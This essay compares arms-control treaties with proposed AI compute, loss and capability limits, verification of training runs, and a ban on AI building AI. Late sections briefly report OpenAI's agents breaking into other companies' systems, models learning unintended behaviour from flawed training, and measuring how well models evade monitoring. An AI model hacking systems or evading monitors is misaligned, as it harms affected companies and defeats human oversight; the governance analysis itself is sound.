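The gap between bans and other written limits is large, but most of the 27 bans were partial, forbidding only the use of a weapon or its deployment in a particular place, such as the moon. Only six forbade every member to possess a kind of weapon. Five of these are among the successes: the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and the regional nuclear-free zones. The sixth, the 1987 INF Treaty, collapsed in 2019. It had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles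 with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

The list is a historical survey, not a random sample, and the people who propose the explanation also made the ratings. A weapon's military value is also hard to judge independently of whether armies gave it up.

### Simple bans and complicated rules

Scharre and Lamberth think complete bans do better in wartime because both sides know exactly what is forbidden. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of their study, describes two conditional rules that broke down. One required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The other limited bombing to military targets, and Germany and Britain at first followed it in the Second World War. In August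 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended.

The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules too, and they often worked. But they needed only two parties, and they limited what each side built in peacetime rather than how its soldiers acted in combat.

Landmines offer the closest comparison, because governments have tried both approaches. A 1980 protocol allowed mines but restricted where armies could lay them and required armies to mark or fence some minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty banned antipersonnel mines entirely, and states have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million. This is good evidence for the ban, but it is not conclusive, because the states least willing to give up mines, including the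 United States, Russia and China, did not join. Russia has used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine.

Members of the cluster-munition treaty promise never to use these weapons, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. But the treaty's definition exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure that the exemption covered an artillery shell it wanted to keep. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty benefits from looking like a complete ban, since that helps to stigmatise the weapon. If they are right, a treaty can include a threshold and still strongly stigmatise a weapon.

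### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The survey rates the treaty "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is generous given that the Soviet Union violated it for most of two decades.

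The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons in any quantity and sets graduated rules for the chemicals themselves. A country may hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous ones, such as nerve agents, for research, medicine and protection. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is also used to make plastics, so industry may produce any amount for peaceful purposes. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200.

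By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, but there have still been serious violations of the ban. Syria joined in 2013 and used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

Inspections probably help explain why the chemical treaty has done better. But it took effect in 1997, after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Unlike the biological treaty in the 1970s, it never had to restrain a superpower that badly wanted the weapons.

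### Departures from the mine and cluster-munition bans

Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five countries border Russia. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

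The five left legally, after six months' notice. They were a small fraction of the 164 states that Scharre and Lamberth counted as members in 2022, but they were among those the ban had come to disadvantage most. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many countries felt they were giving up weapons they were not using. Russia's invasion changed that, though the treaty's text stayed the same.

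A looser treaty might have kept some of them. It could have allowed mines that deactivate themselves after a set time, which the United States uses and which are less dangerous to civilians once a war ends. But it would have looked much like the 1980 rules that failed.

### Two ceilings that ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Japan had to accept a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, resented it, and walked out of the talks on renewing the limits, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

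Compliance was imperfect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, note that two converted American carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for conversions, and that an Italian and a Japanese cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Japan's battleship *Yamato*, which they also cite, is a poor example because Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. Still, the treaty held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, even as the powers went on buying other weapons.

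New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, at the end of the only extension it allowed.

Kommersant reports that Moscow had offered to keep New START's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

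In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). China was still resisting a three-way treaty, partly because its arsenal is smaller (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*, 2026).

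New START ended without a replacement, although the survey's 2022 table lists the American and Russian ceilings as one of only two successes among limits set above zero.

### What high compliance can hide

Downs and colleagues warn against judging treaties by how well states obey them. They imagine a school board member who goes to concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have greatly reduced rehearsals, and in a rival district that made no cuts. She hears about equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose treaties they expect to be able to keep.

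They propose measuring a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what those states would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and would both gain from lower ones. A country that cheats gains until the other punishes it by raising tariffs again. If the treaty cuts tariffs by only 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer punishments, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even permanent punishment is not enough. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. Deeper cuts can be harder to enforce without anyone being dishonest.

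Some arms treaties required little of the states that signed them. SALT II, which American and Soviet leaders signed in 1979, allowed the number of missiles with several independently aimed warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence that states would obey a demanding one.

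Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and the first START agreement were deeper. START cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent. But both treaties came as the Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union might have made some of the cuts anyway.

A complete ban can also be shallow, meaning that it requires little change in a country's behavior. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was shallow for the United States, which had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It required much more change from the Soviet Union, which violated it.

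### Why inspections can make a treaty impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that better checks for cheating create a security risk, because inspectors who see enough to catch violations may also learn things their own government could exploit in a war.

Their model shows how much checking a deal needs. Leaving out the discount for delay, a state will comply if:

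(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

- p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given year.
- d is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful programme that year.
- S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses once the programme comes to light.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than after being punished.
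- k is the cost of the programme.

Suppose p is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If G is 60, the right-hand side is 5, and the other side needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detection each year. If G is 30, it needs only 11 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret bombs would change the balance of power much more if the state was supposed to have none. Their point applies only where the first small violation brings a large gain. It is much weaker for nuclear tests, since designers learn little from the smallest ones.

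By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct some inspections. The security office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors who saw enough to clear Iraq might also have learned how to reach him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

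After the First World War, the great powers limited warships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Monitoring armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Even with warships, spies could determine number much more easily than weight, and according to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

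Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that avoid the conflict between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time for the INF Treaty, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed to more limited inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of legal ones.

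### Telling forbidden and permitted uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add two properties of the technology itself. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. The other is how widely armies and industry use the technology, since inspectors of a widely used one may learn many unrelated secrets. They coded 24 technologies, some of them more than once as the technology changed:

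| | Narrowly used | Widely used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: treaties with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no treaties |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty they found in the worst group. Its lack of inspections fits their theory, as does the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft system of checks, partly because visits might expose defence and business secrets.

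They also explain why a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964 but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. By the 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better spy satellites. Both changes probably helped. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so they don't provide independent support for the theory they share.

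Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst group, because its purpose may be visible only in the software and it will have uses almost everywhere. They suggest regulating what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

### How much the form of a limit explains

The selection problem accounts for some of the bans' better record. At least six of the 21 successful bans forbade things that no armed force relied on: weapons in Antarctica, on the moon, in orbit and on the seabed, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. Excluding those six leaves 21 bans, of which 15 (71 per cent) succeeded, still a far higher rate than for limits above zero, of which two out of eleven (18 per cent) succeeded.

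But the limits above zero often faced harder conditions. Two of the six that failed tried to regulate the use of submarines and mines in war. Two more, on missile defences and on conventional forces in Europe, collapsed after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia were also worried about other countries.

Treaties between the same two powers provide a fairer comparison, and in these the form of the limit seems to have made little difference to how long it lasted. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed a limited number of missile defences. Each lasted about 30 years. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, citing threats from North Korea and Iran. The INF Treaty ended after Russia violated it, and both governments had complained that it did not restrain China.

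Making the ban complete probably mattered a good deal for landmines, because many armies had to follow the rule in wartime and outsiders could not check every minefield. An army that keeps mines for permitted uses can misuse them in an emergency, and destroying them removes that risk. A complete ban therefore probably helps most where many parties would otherwise have to restrain themselves under pressure. The survey includes only eleven limits above zero, too few to support a more exact estimate.

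## How long would a threshold for AI training last?

A fixed limit on training compute would probably remain effective for only a few years. If developers keep improving their methods at the recent rate, in about two and a half years they could match today's leading models with a hundredth of the compute. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would then apply to universities and eventually to hobbyists. A limit on what models can do would avoid that problem, but nobody can yet measure AI capabilities well enough to prevent disputes over who has crossed the limit.

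### Why the laws count operations

Before a company trains a model, a regulator can find out roughly how much computation the training will take, but not what the model will be able to do. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large training run needs many chips, a lot of power and considerable coordination, so it can produce evidence before the model is complete. Compute has also been a fair guide to capability, since developers using similar methods have generally got better models by using more of it. Few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold does not restrict anyone else.

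The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, or change the threshold.

California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish safety information when they release a model and report critical incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have also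 enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The thresholds in Europe and California trigger requirements rather than bans, so a company may train a model of any size if it meets them. When such a threshold goes out of date, some dangerous models fall below it and escape scrutiny. If a treaty instead banned training above the same threshold, anyone could build those models legally once it was out of date.

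California's AI safety law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold is probably only part of the explanation, because the law also defines incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

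McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had supported California's threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25. A federal bill that the company drafted also uses 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

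David Sacks objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and would burden small developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Anthropic's disclosure undermines the first objection, since most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold and may even have been below it. The objection about small developers will become more persuasive as training gets cheaper. The draft bill partly addresses it by letting the government block a model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)).

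### A ban made of thresholds

Even people who want AI development to halt end up counting operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but inspectors cannot test for a system that nobody has built. Scher and colleagues therefore sort training runs by size:

| Operations | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
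| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

The draft's limit is strict by present standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would bar anyone from training another model on that scale.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second without a break, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of this size could reach 10^22 operations and break the approval rule in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 and break the ban.

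Governments could change these deliberately low numbers later. An executive council would run the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can adapt quickly. In the missile regime, by contrast, any of the 35 members can block a change. A council of two could still deadlock, especially if one country was ahead in AI.

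### How quickly the number drifts

How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast developers learn to do more with the same computation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the number of operations needed to match a well-known 2012 image recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a later estimate of about threefold a year.

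*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The study combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability, so that old and new models could be compared even if they had never been tested on the same benchmark.

Suppose a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C / g^t operations, and it comes within a limit of L operations when:

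t = log(C / L) / log(g)

If C is 10^26 and g is 6, the requirement falls to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It reaches the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 after log(100) / log(6), or about 2.6 years. The table gives results for other rates. The last row covers a scenario in which AI assistance produces two years of sixfold progress in one year.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after one year | Years until 10^24 is enough |
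| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 8.7 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

These figures assume that the rate stays constant, that new methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones, and that whoever trains the model knows the methods. The last two assumptions probably make the drift look too fast, because some improvements may help only at large scale, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a small developer would be some way behind. The first assumption may make the drift look too slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress has accelerated on three of four measures of capability, mostly because of models that reason at length before they answer.

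The starting point is uncertain too, though it matters much less than the rate of improvement. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations. At sixfold improvement a year, starting from that figure would extend the estimate from 2.6 years to 3.2, while starting from 5 × 10^25 would cut it to 2.2.

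That is why the institute's draft also bans research into better algorithms. If the research ban worked perfectly, the limit of 10^24 operations would never need to be lowered. If it failed completely and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. In principle, 16 unmonitored chips could perform that many in about 11 months, although a large model might not fit in their memory.

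Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, although this does not change the number needed for a given capability. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold a year. If a model cost $100 million to train today, an equally good one would cost about $1.6 million in two years, so monitors would have to watch many more owners of chips.

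### Computation after training

A limit on training also does not restrict how much computation a model uses after it is trained. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities without a new training run if their operators let them compute for longer.

Reasoning about a single problem takes far less computation than training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Producing 10 million tokens of reasoning about a hard problem would therefore take about 2 × 10^18 operations, one fifty-millionth of 10^26. Even a thousand times as much reasoning would fall far below any threshold in current law.

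Regulators could instead limit what a company does with all its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every use of their chips and cap the share that goes to capabilities research, which in their example falls from 66 per cent to 20. The cap would cover AI agents that run experiments as well as the training of new models. But auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. With extra auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6 per cent. The cap would also become less effective over time, because better methods would let companies achieve more with the same 20 per cent.

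### Limiting how well a model predicts

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit that accounts for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

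Better algorithms lower the loss even when the number of operations stays the same, so developers could not use them to evade a limit on loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models.

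It is hard to know how soon companies would reach such a limit, because their rate of progress can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.03 below the company's present loss would take about 16 months to reach at the old rate and about ten weeks at the new one.

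Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself. The most important is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

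| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ho and colleagues, whose method is the basis for the index, rank the four models in the same order.

Kaplan also objects that a company could very easily make its loss look worse, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to teach models to behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has some evidence for this, since it found that flawed training exercises had contributed to recent incidents.

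*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat a limit based on loss. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Companies also split words into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. If one company's model has a loss of 1.2 on a word it treats as a single token, an equally good model that splits the word in two would average 0.6 per token. An independent body could correct for this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text.

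Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended or someone broke it, capabilities could jump. They still think the limit would help, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time.

Kaplan would track three other things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures describe the danger better than a count of operations does, but they are all harder to determine.

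### How companies define dangerous AI research

Leading AI companies have used capability thresholds in their own safety policies since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Three companies have such definitions for automated AI research, and all three have rewritten them:

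| Company | Earlier definition | Later definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | October 2024: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or fits two years of progress into one | February 2026: a model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| OpenAI | December 2023: a model can do AI research on its own, such as finding and confirming a way to double efficiency | April 2025: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
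| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a model could speed up algorithmic progress threefold, or automate AI research cheaply | February 2025: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

The OpenAI entries describe the company's "critical" level. OpenAI's 2025 policy also has a lower level, called "high", at which a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

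Some rewriting is reasonable, because the early definitions were guesses about future systems. An entry-level researcher is also an odd measure for a model that excels at some tasks but is unreliable at others. But Anthropic replaced that test with a more demanding one as its models approached the old one, and in the same revision dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. A company that writes, applies and revises its own threshold can always find a technical reason to move it, whereas a legal threshold would at least force the company to persuade someone else.

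Several of the definitions also depend on comparing rates of progress, which is hard. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. If the step from 120 to 121 on a capability index differs in size from the step from 140 to 141, then "twice as fast" has no clear meaning. His objection is weaker against a threshold that names a task, such as running a research project without help, because a tester only needs to see whether the model can do it.

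An overall score can also hide the ability that matters most. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted. A company could therefore build a model that was unusually good at programming and AI research while staying below a limit on general capability.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Outsiders could use these figures to see changes in the research process that no test of a single model could reveal. But the figures would come from the companies themselves, so they would be only as reliable as the auditors who checked them.

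### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers how rival governments would check a compute limit. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. To confirm that a run stayed below the line, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information would reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between verifying a limit and protecting military secrets for older weapons.

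Daley adds that AI can make the conflict worse. Better analysis helps monitors find a secret training run, but it also helps them extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones stored years earlier. A government that fears this will hand over less information. The other side then has more doubts, which politicians who dislike the treaty can use to demand more intrusive checks, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Improved monitoring can therefore leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

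He proposes three remedies:

- **Separate the answer from the secrets.** Monitoring equipment should reveal whether a run was legal and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what it revealed. Daley calls this "filterability".
- **Test the doubts in advance.** A panel that both sides trust should try out possible ways of cheating and publish how likely they are to work, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw.
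- **Experiment together early.** Scientists from both countries should test monitoring systems before their governments take fixed positions, as seismologists did for two decades before the nuclear test ban.

Daley admits nobody has shown that filterability works against a hostile state. He also wants monitoring during training, because detecting an illegal run after someone has copied the model gives no useful warning.

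The nuclear record partly supports his argument, since the negotiators of 1963 were arguing over inspections that would have provided both reassurance and a chance to spy. But when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, the extra access calmed the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. In each test, they only had to measure the size of one announced explosion. A data centre would be harder to inspect, because it may do legal, secret and forbidden work on the same chips.

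Verification would become harder each time the parties lowered a compute limit, because monitors would need to examine smaller clusters in more places and governments would have more secrets to protect.

### Fixed, falling and capability-based limits

| | Fixed compute limit | Falling compute limit | Capability limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What outsiders check | Chips, power and usage records | The same, at more and smaller sites | Test results and the model itself |
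| When they can act | Before or during training | Before or during training | Mostly after some training |
| How it is likely to fail | Better methods bring dangerous models under it | It reaches ordinary users | Companies dispute or game the tests |

A falling limit works well for a while. If California cut its threshold sixfold every year, it would stand at about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, still far more than most universities could use. The draft treaty's prohibition starts lower, at 10^24, and three years of sixfold cuts would take it to 4.6 × 10^21, which a single H100 could reach in less than two months. No government could monitor every such chip without enormous intrusion, so a falling limit can delay the problem but cannot replace control over research.

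Whether a limit should fall at all depends on its purpose. Sacks wants rules that apply only to companies at the frontier, and such a threshold might have to rise as leading companies use more computation. Scher and colleagues want to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, so their threshold has to fall as methods improve. If a legislature does not say which purpose its threshold serves, legislators will argue about the purpose again at every revision.

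The most practical national law would probably require testing for models above a fairly low compute threshold and use the results to decide what their developers may do. A small company whose model crossed the threshold would then have to have it tested, but would not automatically face a ban. Testers could examine partly trained models as well as finished ones, which would reduce the risk of finding a danger too late.

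The law should also make revision the default. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but legislators can ignore its advice. They could instead let the threshold fall automatically unless they vote to keep it. Regulators could calculate the reduction if companies reported how many operations they used to train each model and independent testers scored the models. If a 2027 model matched the best 2026 model with a quarter of the operations, the threshold would fall to a quarter of its previous level. The threshold would not change if the new model needed just as many operations.

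## Could a full ban on AI systems that build AI be defined and enforced?

Governments could write a full ban on AI systems that build AI, but the versions that are easiest to define would either forbid most of the ways AI companies now work or change very little. Enforcement would be hard too, because inspectors would have to determine whether a person or an AI system did a piece of research. A ban on training more capable models, whether people or AI systems design them, would be easier to check, though it would forbid much more.

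### How much of the work AI already does

The zero-yield standard for nuclear tests relies on the physical difference between a chain reaction that sustains itself and one that dies out. AI development has no comparable dividing line, because AI systems have taken over the work gradually. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At OpenAI, spending on AI per researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August 2026, according to a chart that Willison (2026) described.

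Research is less automated than programming. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

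People are still better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

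Outsiders cannot yet tell how much all this speeds up progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could be as low as 1.1 times or as high as 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive private data and Anthropic's cooperation, so an inspector from a rival country would struggle to give a firmer answer.

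### No AI contribution at all

The strictest ban would forbid any use of AI in developing a new model. Enforcing it would not require measuring AI's share of the work or judging developers' intentions. But engineers would have to abandon current practice and work roughly as they did before 2023, when they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code.

A full ban would also take away tools that make AI products more reliable. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Governments could exempt safety work, but fixing a bug in a training program can make the resulting model both safer and more capable, so the exemption could soon cover much ordinary development.

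Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat existing code. If AI wrote most of a company's code, the company might break the ban just by using its own software. A sensible law would exempt work done before a certain date, but that would give today's leading companies an advantage that newcomers could not legally reproduce.

A full ban would be easy to evade. An engineer could ask a chatbot for an idea at home and type up the answer at work, and the code would contain no reliable sign of where it came from. Radioactive gas can reveal a nuclear test, but an investigator enforcing this ban would need the engineer's chat history or a confession.

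### No training run without a human decision

A much weaker rule would let AI do any amount of the work as long as a person decided to start each training run. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes a similar example, a ban on self-improvement without explicit human authorisation. The rule would change little now, because people at the leading companies still set the goals, and large runs are expensive enough that somebody presumably approves them.

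Companies could also comply without exercising much control. If AI agents proposed 400 changes to a training program in a day, one engineer with eight hours to approve them would have 72 seconds for each. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, which creates pressure to approve changes faster. A manager could also give a single approval for a year-long project in which AI systems start hundreds of runs, each building on the last.

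Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by requiring a named person to approve every run above a certain size and explain in writing what had changed since the previous one. This would usefully stop AI systems from starting large runs on their own, but it would not prevent an approved process from moving too fast for people to follow.

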